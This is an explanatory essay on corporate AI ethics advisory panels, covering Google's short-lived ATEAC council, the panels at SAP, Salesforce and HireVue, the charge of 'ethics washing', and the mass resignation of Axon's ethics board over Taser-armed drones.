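In 2018, while DeepMind's health panel was in its last year, thousands of Google employees petitioned against the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone imagery and could have made drone strikes more accurate. Google said it would not renew the contract, and that June it published its AI Principles, which included a list of uses it would not pursue. According to *Advanced Technology External Advisory Council*, the list covered weapons, surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", and technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. The following spring, Google invited outsiders to advise it on applying the principles.

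### Eight members and four meetings

Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer, announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) at a conference in San Francisco on 26 March 2019. Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) named eight members.

| Member | Field | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Alessandro Acquisti | Behavioural economics and privacy | Professor, Carnegie Mellon University |
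| Bubacarr Bah | Applied mathematics | Senior researcher, African Institute for Mathematical Sciences |
| Joanna Bryson | Psychology and AI | Associate professor, University of Bath |
| William Burns | Foreign policy | President, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace |
| De Kai | Language processing and machine learning | Professor, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology |
| Luciano Floridi | Philosophy and digital ethics | Professor, University of Oxford |
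| Dyan Gibbens | Industrial engineering and unmanned systems | Chief executive of Trumbull, a drone company |
| Kay Coles James | Public policy | President, Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank |

The members were to serve until the end of 2019 and meet four times, starting in April. Google planned to publish a report summarising their discussions. The work was unpaid, according to Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019).

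Walker said the council would have no set agenda and no power to veto projects, but that its reports "will help keep us honest" (MIT Technology Review, *Google appoints an “AI council” to head off controversy*, 2019). He wanted the members to help choose the topics (ITPro, *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI*). The announcement did not mention any right to see documents or question staff. DeepMind Health's panel, by comparison, had a budget and had read the company's unredacted contracts.

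*What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (Bryson, 2019) gives the fullest account of the planned work. Google had drafted a policy on face recognition and wanted the members to spend their whole first meeting "stress testing" it. That day would have been at least a quarter of the time Google expected from them, so the whole commitment was about four days a year. Nobody could review all of Google's AI work in four days, but a day on one unpublished policy might have been useful. Bryson wanted to ask, for example, whether the policy also covered software that learns about people from their posture, voice or the way they use a pen on a tablet. She stressed that ATEAC was not an ethics board and that nobody had meant it to control Google's executives.

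### From announcement to closure

Some AI experts objected to Gibbens and James on the day of the announcement. Gibbens ran a drone company with customers in defence, and Google had recently promised to leave Maven. James's organisation, the Heritage Foundation, opposed regulating carbon emissions and took a hard line on immigration. James herself had tweeted against the Equality Act, a bill to prohibit discrimination on the basis of sex, sexual orientation and gender identity.

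That weekend, Acquisti announced on Twitter that he would not join. He wrote that he worked on fairness, rights and inclusion in AI but did not believe the council was "the right forum" for him, according to the BBC's *Google's ethics board shut down*. He declined to explain further, so it is unclear whether James's appointment was his reason.

On Monday 1 April, a group of employees published an open letter calling for James's removal, which Gizmodo reproduced in full. They did not ask Google to close the council. They accused Google of valuing "proximity to power" over the wellbeing of trans people, other LGBTQ people and immigrants. They wrote that AI's harms fall most heavily on people who are already marginalised, through systems that do not recognise trans people or "see" women of colour, and through tools for police surveillance and the profiling of immigrants. They thought Google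 should put representatives of such groups at the centre of its decisions.

Press reports of the number of signatures on the letter ranged from hundreds to about 2,500, partly because the total was still rising. When the council closed, the organisers claimed more than 2,300 Google employees and more than 300 outside supporters. A later copy of the letter, listed by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, is credited to 2,476 employees. Kowitt (2019) reports in *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council* that 20,000 people had walked out a few months earlier over Google's handling of sexual harassment, about eight times as many. A separate petition called for Gibbens to be removed, according to a Vox article that the blog pbokelly (2019) excerpted, but it drew much less attention.

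The remaining members had to explain why they were staying. Floridi had not known who the others would be. On 3 April he wrote on Facebook that asking for James's advice was "a grave error" and that he had personally recommended her removal. He stayed because he was not convinced that "resigning before even trying" was the best course (quoted in The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council*, 2019). Bryson also stayed. She said that if she and James had attended the same meetings, she would have tried to persuade James of her view. In her own defence, she also wrote of James, "Believe it or not, I know worse about one of the other people", which invited suspicion of the whole group.

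Google closed the council on Thursday 4 April, before it had met. In a note added to the original announcement, the company wrote that "in the current environment, ATEAC can't function as we wanted" and that it was "going back to the drawing board". Bryson had been waiting to see whether Google would defend the appointment or correct it. She had not believed people who warned her that Google would simply abandon the council, and the next day she tweeted that she had been wrong and that those who had called her naive were right.

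The following week, James wrote in *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible* (James, 2019) that employees had called her a bigot because they did not want a conservative advising the company. She compared their hostility to what she had faced in 1961 as one of two dozen black children who integrated a white school in Virginia. She argued that Google had given in to "a rage mob".

### Why it failed

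One explanation is that Google chose the council's members carelessly. MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* asked about a dozen experts what had gone wrong, and several criticised the selection. Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University noted that Google had announced the council without explaining its criteria. Ellen Pao, the founder of the diversity group Project Include, thought Google had made a huge mistake by not telling the members who they would be working with. Floridi's experience supports her, since Google could have heard his objection in private if it had shown him the list early enough.

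Google probably knew James's views when it appointed her and misjudged how people would react. According to the open letter, the person who took credit for choosing her defended the decision, saying she was there to ensure "diversity of thought". People at Google told Bryson that they had looked for members who knew things the company didn't, who would say what they thought regardless of political correctness, and who would still listen to others. Bryson concluded that Google had got the council it wanted.

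The evidence better supports the view that Google wanted political balance more than input from the people its products might harm. James wrote that her foundation was concerned about reports that Google suppressed conservative voices, and that the invitation reassured her. An MIT Technology Review article, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Employees Are Lining Up To Trash Google's AI Ethics Council*, suggested that Google may have created the council, and included Gibbens and James, to appease its right-wing critics. This is plausible but speculative, and it does not explain why Google chose the other six members. Google employees told Bryson that no member was supposed to represent a particular class of people.

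Liz Fong-Jones, a former employee who signed the letter, told Kowitt that staff had been asking Google to bring marginalised people into its discussions of AI and that the company had done the opposite. The council's membership partly supports her criticism. Google had picked five academics, two think-tank presidents and a chief executive. Some members were based in Africa and Asia, but Google's announcement did not present anyone as speaking for the groups named in the letter. Google could have invited both a prominent conservative and an advocate for trans people, which would have made the appeal to diversity of thought more convincing.

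Vox argued that the council was badly designed regardless of who sat on it, because eight unpaid people could not understand everything Google was doing in four meetings. *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*, by O'Brien and Lerman, quotes Liz O'Sullivan, who had left another AI company over its work on Project Maven. She said companies seem to create boards "for the press of it all", without giving them the authority to restrain the company. Critics at the time called this practice ethics washing.

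The council was weak, as Walker had said at the launch, but it is unclear whether this weakness caused the collapse. The employees who signed the letter objected that Google was treating James's views as worthy of inclusion in its decisions, not that the council had too little power. Their objection would matter more if the council had power, so a council that could veto products might well have provoked a worse fight over who sat on it.

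The council's lack of power probably contributed to its closure in two other ways. Google had published no charter or selection criteria, and the members had done no work yet, so critics had little to judge the council by except its eight members. No product needed the council's approval, so Google could close it without disrupting its business.

James's explanation, that staff would not tolerate a conservative, has some support. The signatories wanted her removed before she had attended a meeting. Bryson, who describes herself as a liberal, thought political diversity on the council made sense and told The Register that "bullying and shunning" were not solutions. But the employees objected to James's positions on trans people and immigrants, not to conservatives in general, and Floridi, who didn't work for Google, also wanted her removed. James did not address her opposition to the Equality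 Act in her article. She wrote only that the other members had lost the chance to question her about her policy views.

The disagreement was about whether those views were relevant to the job. The employees reasonably argued that they were, because someone advising on face recognition has to consider what happens to people whom the software misclassifies. But many American conservatives opposed the Equality Act, so a rule that excluded its opponents would have excluded much of the political right. Google should have decided before the announcement whether it accepted that consequence, and been ready to explain why. Instead it "pulled the plug rather than defend themselves", as Bryson told Forbes. When Business Insider asked Google about this criticism, a spokesman sent the closure statement again.

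### After the council

In its closure notice, Google promised to find "different ways of getting outside opinions" but did not name a new body. Its internal reviews of AI projects continued, and by 2021 they included reviews by the executive-led Advanced Technology Review Council. Bryson assumed that Google still had its face recognition policy, but now without outsiders to test it.

At least one of the letter's supporters, Meredith Whittaker, said she had trouble at work afterwards. Whittaker led Google's Open Research project and had helped organise the 2018 walkout. She wrote in emails that, after the council closed, she learned that her role would be "changed dramatically" and that she would have to abandon her work on AI ethics to stay at the company. This account comes from the AI Now Institute, which she co-founded, and is based on her own statements.

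The AI Principles lasted almost six years longer than the council. Evan Selinger, the philosopher who had questioned the secrecy around DeepMind's ethics board in 2014, was already sceptical of the principles in 2019. People in universities, civil society and technology companies had told him that Google could interpret them in ways that would never compromise its long-term growth, partly because the company had not clearly defined how it would enforce them.

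In February 2025, Google rewrote the principles and dropped the list of uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance. The new version includes a general commitment to oversight and due diligence that refers to international law and human rights, but it no longer lists any prohibited uses. Google had written the original list itself and did not need anyone's consent to delete it.

Demis Hassabis, who had made a ban on military use a condition of selling DeepMind, defended the new principles in a blog post with James Manyika, a Google senior vice president. They argued that democracies should lead AI development in an increasingly competitive world, and that companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security.

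## The ethics panels of 2018 to 2020 and the charge of ethics washing

Google's council collapsed in public, but other companies set up ethics panels around the same time with much less trouble. The business software companies SAP and Salesforce had panels by February 2019, as did HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants. Outsiders learned little about what these panels did. Critics saw such arrangements as ethics washing, and by 2019 they were using the charge to argue against corporate ethics work in general.

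### Three company panels

SAP (2018) announced its panel in September 2018 and said that no other European technology company had one. TDWI's *SAP Creates Ethics Advisory Panel for AI* (2018) lists five confirmed members, including Peter Dabrock, a theologian at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, and Henning Kagermann, a former chief executive of SAP. The panel was supposed to "ensure the adoption" of SAP's new AI principles and develop them further with a steering committee of SAP executives. Nine senior leaders of the company, rather than the panel, had written the principles, according to IT Supply Chain's *SAP's Guiding Principles for Artificial Intelligence*.

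SAP has since turned its principles into company procedure. It adopted a formal AI ethics policy in January 2022. The *SAP AI Ethics Handbook* (Lombana Diaz and Welsch, 2023), which SAP updated in May 2026, sets out red lines, high-risk cases and an ethics assessment process. It is unclear how much of this came from the panel's advice, or whether the panel still meets.

Salesforce created an Office of Ethical and Humane Use after an outcry over its work for US Customs and Border Protection. In July 2018 its co-chief executive, Marc Benioff, tweeted that employees had asked him to review how the agency used the company's software, according to MediaPost's *Salesforce Hires Paula Goldman As Chief Ethical Officer*. The office set up an advisory council in its first few months. One member, Paula Goldman of the investment firm Omidyar Network, became head of the office in January 2019. She already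 knew the work, but advisers who might be offered a job have a reason to agree with the company.

The council's clearest effect was on the company's guiding principles, which cover human rights, privacy, safety, honesty and inclusion. Salesforce says it developed them with its leadership, the council and other outsiders, after surveying employees. *Pioneering technology, responsibly*, by Principia Advisory, a consultancy that worked on the project, adds that the principles were tried out on some live business decisions. In March 2026 Salesforce's website still listed an Ethical Use Advisory Council among its governance structures.

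HireVue (2019) announced an Expert Advisory Board with specialists in data privacy, algorithmic bias, behavioural science and data science, who would advise on those subjects and on diversity. HireVue had already consulted them on its AI principles. Its technology chief, Loren Larsen, acknowledged the public distrust behind the move, complaining in Recruiting Trends' *Vendor Hopes to Combat 'Societal Distrust' of AI* of an assumption that companies like his were "just out to make a buck".

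In January 2021 HireVue said its software would stop analysing applicants' faces in recorded interviews. An ethics board might hope to achieve such a change, but there are several other explanations. A year earlier the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, had complained to the Federal Trade Commission that HireVue's tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias. EPIC (2021) reported that HireVue acknowledged the public outcry. *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (Kahn, 2021) reported that the announcement coincided with an outside audit. HireVue itself said that language analysis had improved so much that visual analysis "no longer significantly added value", according to HR Acuity's *Recruiting Tech Firm Backs Away from Facial Analysis*.

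The board may have pressed for the change too. But even without ethical advice, a company might well drop a feature that adds little accuracy and attracts a federal complaint.

### The argument against the panels

Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits the term "ethics-washing" to a talk that Chris Marsden, a legal scholar, gave in May 2018. Critics have stressed different parts of the charge, but together their argument runs roughly as follows:

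1. Companies fund ethics work to hold off binding rules.
2. A panel without power cannot change what a company does.
3. The company offers the panel's existence as proof that it is responsible.
4. So the panel does harm, because the company's conduct stays the same while binding rules become less likely.

### Do companies use ethics to hold off the law?

Some of the best evidence on ethics washing comes from a public body. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was one of 52 experts who wrote AI ethics guidelines for the European Commission. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that 26 of the 52 came from companies or their lobbying associations, and only four were experts in ethics. SAP was linked to the group through an employee, a lobbying association, and the group's chairman, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

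Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, of the online retailer Zalando, were assigned to draft "red lines", things nobody in Europe should do with AI. Their list included scoring citizens, researching autonomous weapons and automatically identifying people by their faces. Metzinger said industry members pushed to delete the term, and neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final version. Ursula Pachl, of the European consumer organisation BEUC, also said the head of the lobbying association Digitaleurope had made sure "red lines" was removed. The association's head declined to comment.

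Two first-hand accounts are good evidence that industry members weakened the guidelines, but the members' motive is harder to establish. In an op-ed quoted in Haggstrom's *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), Metzinger wrote that industry cultivates ethical debates "to buy time". The timetable gives his claim some support, because the group suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 for fear that the guidelines would be late. But this does not show that anyone planned the delay. Industry was also not behind every deletion, since a section on long-term risks was removed after two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi (later named to Google's council), threatened to withdraw.

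*The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019), Rodrigo Ochigame's article in The Intercept, offers more direct evidence about motives. Ochigame spent 14 months as a graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab under Joichi Ito, who financed projects through a $27 million AI ethics fund. The lab belonged to the Partnership on AI, which five large technology companies had founded in 2016. In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement on a California bill that expanded the use of algorithms in deciding whom to jail before trial. Ochigame and several colleagues opposed such tools altogether, but the draft treated the tools' faults as a technical problem that better data could solve.

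Ito complained privately to a financier that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say". In January 2019 he met Mustafa Suleyman, the Partnership's founding co-chair, who had also chosen the members of DeepMind Health's panel. According to Ochigame, they discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become a "whitewashing" effort, though both claimed their original intentions had been nobler. Neither man responded to The Intercept.

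The emails are unusually candid, but the bill is a weak example of corporate self-interest because, as Ochigame acknowledges, none of the major companies in the Partnership sold the tools in question. The final statement also conceded that many experts thought nobody should be detained on the basis of a score alone. Microsoft's lobbying on facial recognition, a product it did sell, is a better example. While four US cities were banning their own agencies from using the technology, Microsoft was backing a milder law in Washington state that would require tests for bias.

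Ochigame distinguishes between no law, a moderate law that requires technical adjustments, and a restrictive law that limits or bans a technology. Companies tend to support the first two and oppose the third. This distinction makes the charge of ethics washing more realistic, since large companies can afford to comply with a moderate law, but also harder to refute, because a moderate law counts as a success for the lobbyists. Bans are clearer evidence against the charge. The four cities passed theirs when enthusiasm for corporate ethics was at its height, and in 2024 the European Union adopted the AI Act, which prohibits social scoring. If companies hoped that ethics would prevent binding rules, they were at best partly successful.

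None of this evidence is about a company's own advisory panel. The closest evidence from the three companies above is Benioff's remark in September 2018 that "we are not relying on our government leaders", reported in CIO Australia's *Marc Benioff calls for "ethical and humane use of technology"* (2018). But he said the same of business leaders and charities, so the remark is weak evidence that Salesforce set up its council to avoid regulation.

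### Can advisers without power change anything?

Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people who worked on ethics at large technology companies for *Owning Ethics* (2019). Most were employees with ethics in their job descriptions, so the study is better evidence about internal staff than about outside panels. Still, the interviewees described pressures that outside advisers would also face. A senior research leader said that people would ignore an ethics process they saw as a pointless obstacle "because they don't have to". Another interviewee said that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot.

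These comments suggest that powerless advisers can change a product when the change requires little sacrifice, or when ignoring them looks damaging to the company. DeepMind Health fits this pattern because it readily changed its app's design but did not address its panel's warning about Alphabet. HireVue's decision on facial analysis would fit too, if its board had any part in it. Axon's decision in 2019 to follow its board's advice and keep face recognition off police body cameras is stronger evidence that a panel without power can change a company's conduct, because it concerned what the company would sell. Still, it is plausible that such panels rarely succeed when following their advice would require a large sacrifice.

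Even this may be too pessimistic, because successes are hard to see. Metcalf and colleagues point out that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch. If SAP's panel had talked the company out of a harmful product in 2019, the public would probably never have heard about it. But a company with a useless panel could also hint at successes that nobody can check.

### Panels as proof of responsibility

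There is better evidence that companies use their panels as proof of good conduct. HireVue lists the creation of its board as part of a "long, established track record" on ethical AI, although it is unclear whether the board still exists. DeepMind's clinicians cited their health panel as evidence of openness before the panel had published anything.

Wagner's example also involves DeepMind. At a conference, a member of its ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company was acting, while blaming the British government for the unlawful transfer of the Royal Free's records. This is a single anecdote about an unnamed employee, and she had some grounds for placing the legal blame elsewhere, since the Information Commissioner's finding applied only to the hospital trust. But her remarks illustrate well enough Wagner's point that talk of ethics can distract from a legal failure.

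A company can honestly mention its ethics panel, but doing so misleads people when it suggests power or scrutiny that the panel doesn't have. SAP came close to this when it said that outside advisers would "ensure" the adoption of its principles. Google was more straightforward about its council. Kent Walker said at the launch that it would have no veto.

Floridi (2019), in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*, argues for distinguishing between different abuses of ethics. He uses "ethics lobbying" for exploiting ethics to delay or avoid necessary laws, and "bluewashing" for misleading claims or superficial measures that make an organisation look more ethical than it is. A company can do either without the other. HireVue, for example, wanted its board to help with its reputation, but says it supports an Illinois law on AI in video interviews.

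### Do weak panels do harm?

A panel that achieves nothing does harm only if things would have gone better without it. The Partnership on AI shows how this could happen. One of Ochigame's colleagues wrote that the membership of MIT and the American Civil Liberties Union served "a legitimating function", although neither had any power there. Ochigame urged Ito to leave the partnership and form a rival alliance, but the lab stayed. Metcalf and colleagues describe another possible harm inside companies, where staff who complete a checklist may think they have dealt with ethics and can stop looking for problems.

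These harms are plausible, but nobody has measured them for the panels at SAP, Salesforce or HireVue. If the realistic alternative was no outside advice and no new law, a weak panel may have been slightly better than nothing.

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agrees that ethics washing is on the rise, but argues that the backlash has led people to wrongly treat moral philosophy as if it were just ethics boards and self-regulation. She sees ethics as a way of asking which policies are justified, including whether companies should regulate themselves at all.

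Her argument counters the claim that bad ethics boards show ethics to be useless, but it does not defend the panels. She says that moral philosophy does not require any particular governance structure, so a reader could agree with her entirely and still want every corporate ethics board closed. The critics themselves rely on moral judgements when they call a company's conduct wrong. Metzinger seems to agree, since he called the Commission's guidelines the best in the world despite his disappointment, and told Forschung & Lehre (2021) that Europe was right to insist on ethical standards.

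Bietti published her paper at a conference on fairness and accountability that Ochigame lists among the projects supported by Ito's fund and by Google, Facebook and Microsoft. Corporate money may have shaped the field, but the conference still published this criticism.

### Telling a weak panel from a cosmetic one

Some companies that set up weak panels probably mean well. Robin Berjon uses "ethicswishing" for the belief that good intentions and an understanding of technology are enough to make someone ethical in practice. Unlike ethics washing, it involves no intent to deceive. But outsiders can't observe intentions, and intentions can change. Ito thought Suleyman had wanted the Partnership on AI to be more substantive, and that the partnership was "just taking the trajectory that these things take".

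Wagner proposes six minimum criteria for taking an ethical framework seriously:

- It involves outsiders early and regularly.
- It provides for independent external oversight.
- It makes clear how and why decisions were taken.
- It has a stable list of standards and can justify their selection.
- It does not substitute ethics for fundamental or human rights.
- It explains how its commitments relate to existing law, including what happens if they conflict.

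This checklist is useful, but it measures rigour more than sincerity, because a well-meaning company could fail several of the criteria through inexperience and a cynical one with good lawyers could meet most of them on paper.

A better test is whether the company brings its board questions whose answers might cost it money. Suppose HireVue's board had received the evidence on facial analysis in 2019 and advised dropping the feature, and HireVue had refused and given its reasons. The board would have been weak, but HireVue would have been using it for its stated purpose. If HireVue had instead kept its most controversial feature off the agenda, "cosmetic" would be a fair description of the board. Dated records of the board's advice and HireVue's replies would show whether that description fits, and whether the board acted before the complaint to the Federal Trade Commission.

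By this test, DeepMind Health's panel looks weak but not cosmetic, at least at first, because the company showed it unredacted contracts and let it publish criticism. There is too little public evidence to judge the panels at SAP, Salesforce and HireVue.

### The charge against today's AI developers

Critics now make the same charge against the companies that build large language models. Biopolitical Philosophy's blog post *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026) argues that these companies typically hire ethicists to rubber-stamp their latest project while refusing any change that would slow development or reduce profits. It calls the idea that they have a legitimate interest in ethics naive. The incentives behind this argument are real, but companies also have a financial reason to listen to ethicists, since ignoring a good warning can lose them money. The interviewee who said that ethics saves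 money recognized this.

More recently, OpenAI has cited its embedded assessors in support of its White House commitments, again offering outside scrutiny as proof of responsibility while binding rules are absent, though this does not show that one caused the other. METR has stronger publication rights at Anthropic than the panels of 2018 and 2019 are known to have had, so readers will be able to compare METR's findings with what Anthropic does next.

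## Axon's AI Ethics Board and the resignations of 2022

The AI Ethics Board at Axon, the American maker of Tasers and police body cameras, had no more formal power than the panels at SAP, Salesforce and HireVue. But its members published much of their advice, and when most of them quit in June 2022, they published their reasons too. Outsiders can therefore compare the board's advice with what the company did.

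A Taser fires barbed probes that deliver an electric shock. The shock makes a person's muscles contract, so the person is easier to subdue. About 94% of American police agencies issue Tasers.

### How the board worked

Axon launched the board in April 2018. Its job was to advise on AI products for the police and "not to formally approve particular products", according to the board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). Axon picked the first members in consultation with some of them. Those members then suggested others, whom the existing board ratified. By June 2019 the board had eleven members, including computer scientists, lawyers and people with police backgrounds.

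Axon had also invited civil liberties and racial justice advocates, but most declined, some reluctant to sign non-disclosure agreements. That April, about 40 civil rights groups wrote to the board that its work would have no legitimacy unless people from heavily policed communities were central to it. The groups also wanted the board to rule out real-time face recognition on body cameras. A year later the members admitted that the board was still not as diverse as it should be.

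Some members refused their fees or gave them to charity. Axon asked an outside nonprofit, the Policing Project at New York University's law school, to staff the board, and paid it $20,000 towards its costs. The centre drafted the agendas and helped write the reports. Its director, the law professor Barry Friedman, also sat on the board.

In a set of operating principles, Axon promised to give the board a chance to discuss the pros and cons when the company was considering a technology with substantial ethical risks, and to consult the board before launching a product that raised ethical concerns. It also promised to publish one or two reports a year on the board's work, according to Biometric Update's *Axon creates AI-focused ethics board*. Members' non-disclosure agreements covered products in development, but members could discuss a product freely once Axon had made it public. Employees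 could take ethical concerns to a board member who served as ombudsperson.

These arrangements seem to have worked well at first. The members wrote in 2019 that Axon had never refused them information. They mainly complained that Axon's presentations took up too much of the early meetings and that they had once learned about a product just before they were due to discuss it.

### Face recognition and number plates

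The board's first report, in June 2019, was about face recognition on body cameras. The members considered three uses that seemed relatively uncontroversial: identifying a driver who had forgotten her licence, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting people on a short "most wanted" list. They found complications with all three. For example, officers could ask for the driver's consent, but people often don't feel free to refuse a police officer.

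The members concluded that the technology was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. It made more mistakes with people of colour, women and young people, and they thought it should not be used until it performed about equally well for everyone. On the day the report came out, Axon agreed to keep the technology off its cameras, according to the Policing Project's *Responding to call from ethics board* (2019).

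Axon probably gave up little by making this decision at the time. It had told board members that none of its staff were working on a product that matched faces to a database, and the cameras' batteries could not have supported continuous scanning for a whole shift. Because the board had objected to the current state of the technology, Axon could later say that the technology had improved.

In October 2019 the board published a second report, on automated number-plate readers, which Axon was planning to sell. The members called for regulation of the whole industry, according to The ALI Adviser's *As Axon Eyes Entry into ALPR Market*. They later credited the board with persuading Axon to support legislation on the readers, withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media, and set up a separate group of community leaders to comment on its products. Axon also rejected some of the board's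 advice, but the members did not say which.

### The review of Project ION

In 2021 Axon told the board it planned to develop ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot and fire remotely. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes the year of review that followed. Nine former members wrote it with Policing Project staff after leaving the board, so it gives their side of the dispute, but it also presents the case for the drone fairly.

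The members decided to judge ION by the use they found most persuasive. A Taser has a range of at most 25 feet, so an officer facing an armed person may resort to a gun. A drone could bring the Taser within range while the officer stayed back, which might save the person's life.

Board members first designed the safest pilot programme they could. The drone could never carry a lethal weapon, and a human would decide on each use of force. The Taser would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing it complied with the law and the department's policy. Officers would have to be at the scene, and the department would publish a report after every use. All but one member also wanted to require approval from a legislature before a department could take part.

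Axon paid for a review of research on whether Tasers reduce the use of force. Only three of the studies measured cause and effect, and their results were mixed:

- In Chicago, giving officers Tasers increased the use of force by 10% overall without reducing the use of guns, although incidents fell after Axon changed its training materials.
- In Las Vegas, officers used Tasers in place of more serious force, but only in a training exercise where they faced no danger.
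- In the United Kingdom, officers used force 23% more often on shifts with Tasers, but the researchers had not assigned the Tasers at random.

The case for ION depended on Tasers replacing guns, and this evidence gave it little support.

In May 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against the pilot, even assuming that Axon would adopt every safeguard. The four in favour pointed out that American police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year. They thought the safeguards reduced the risks enough to justify a trial in a few cities.

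The eight members in the majority took the possible benefit seriously and accepted that Axon was willing to adopt the safeguards, but they had doubts about the police. Departments often fail to enforce their own rules, and officers who break them almost never pay damages themselves. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, which vary widely in quality, and a successful pilot would lead to sales to many agencies besides the best. Axon could vet a department, but not every officer the department later hired. One study found that in an average year, nearly 1,100 officers in Florida had previously been fired from police jobs.

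These arguments are stronger against selling the drone widely than against a small trial, which could have been limited to well-run departments and might have supplied some of the missing evidence. But the majority had reason to think a trial would make wide sales harder to prevent. They also worried that rivals would follow with armed drones that lacked Axon's safeguards.

### Uvalde and the announcement

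Later that May, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas. The members were just beginning to write up their reasons for the vote when Axon told them it was about to announce Taser drones for schools.

Board members had only a few days' notice, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, which carries Associated Press reports from that week. Friedman said they had "begged the company not to do it". The whole board, including the four who had supported the police pilot, agreed on a statement calling the decision "deeply regrettable".

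On Thursday 2 June, less than three weeks after the vote, Axon said it had "formally begun development" of a drone that could incapacitate a gunman in under 60 seconds. Its plan also included connecting school security cameras to the police and training officers in virtual reality. Axon tweeted the board's dissent shortly afterwards.

The board had briefly discussed school shootings but had never evaluated drones as a response to them. Its safeguards did not fit the new plan well, because the pilot would have required officers at the scene, whereas the school drones were supposed to stop a gunman before officers could get there. The plan also relied on constant camera surveillance, which the members had warned Axon against for years. Several members thought the plan would not work, because gunmen often wear body armour and, as Friedman put it, "Drones can't fly through closed doors." Axon's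 founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, suggested that the drones could travel through vents.

On Monday 6 June, nine members resigned. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had always known they were only advisers and had seen Axon reject their advice before. But they could not accept that the company had bypassed its promise to consult them and rushed ahead while they were urging caution. They accused it of "trading on the tragedy" of Uvalde and of a recent mass shooting in Buffalo.

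The members' own report lists twelve board members, but the Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022) lists thirteen. If there were twelve, at least one of the nine who resigned had voted for the police pilot, so the resignations were not simply a protest by the majority who had opposed it. The board disbanded soon afterwards.

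Axon paused the project at almost the same time. *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings* (Barrett, 2022) dates the pause to Sunday 5 June, while the Associated Press dates it to Monday 6 June. Either way, Smith knew about the resignations, because his statement mentioned the members who had "chosen to withdraw".

### Smith's defence

Smith said he had gone public because he was "catastrophically disappointed" by the police in Uvalde, who had waited more than an hour to confront the gunman. He thought that if he waited another six months, people would forget their pain and focus on what could go wrong with the drones. He denied ignoring the board, saying that Axon had published its criticism and that "our board is not a whitewash". He later regretted that members had left before Axon could address their technical questions.

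He was right that the board was free to criticise him and that he was entitled to reject its advice. Axon had not launched a product, so on a narrow reading it had not broken its promise to consult the board before a launch. But Axon had also promised to talk to the board whenever it was *considering* a technology with substantial ethical risks, and a few days' notice of a finished decision hardly met that promise.

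Smith's argument about timing is weaker. He said the announcement was meant to start a conversation, but Axon had announced the start of formal development, and its share price rose on the news. Friedman said the drones were a couple of years away even on Axon's best timeline, so a few weeks of consultation would have delayed them very little. Public grief may make people more open to a new idea, but it can also make them judge it less carefully, so a company most needs its advisers at such times.

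### The successor council and the return of face recognition

In September 2022 Axon set up an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders to advise on "a limited number of products per year". The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (September 2023) reported that an Axon executive vice president led the council. The Markup found no public reports from the council on Axon's website and no copy of its operating principles. Axon also appeared to have removed the old board's reports from the site. In October 2026, Axon still described the council as independent (Axon, 2026).

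By January 2023, when the former ethics board members published their report on ION, Axon was promoting armed drones again. In July 2023 it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, some of which could distract people with a noise as loud as a rifle. A shareholder, the Jubitz Family Foundation, proposed that Axon stop developing Taser drones. Axon replied that police could have used such a drone in place of lethal force in 57% of fatal police shootings, but did not explain its analysis when The Markup asked. That September, a spokesperson said that interest was highest in "areas of public safety" and that Axon had no such drone for sale.

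Axon has since invested much more in unarmed drones. In November 2026 Axon announced a further $1.2 billion investment in the drone maker Skydio and became Skydio's exclusive distributor to public safety agencies in the United States and Canada. Police use these drones to look at a scene before officers arrive, and the announcement did not mention arming them. The two companies had worked together since March 2021, according to Police1's *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police*, so the deal is not evidence that Axon abandoned the board's advice.

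Axon's return to face recognition bears more directly on the board's legacy. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that searched for about 7,000 people on watch lists, Sentinel Colorado reported. About 50 officers wore the cameras but received no alerts during the trial, because staff reviewed possible matches later. Smith called the trial "early-stage field research" and said the technology had become much more accurate. But Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle could still reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people.

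The board had said in 2019 that it would reconsider face recognition once the technology was far more accurate and worked equally well for different groups. By 2025 the board no longer existed, so Axon could decide for itself whether the technology was ready for a trial. Friedman called on the company to publish its evaluations. He also objected that the police had gone ahead without the debate among local legislators that the board had considered essential.

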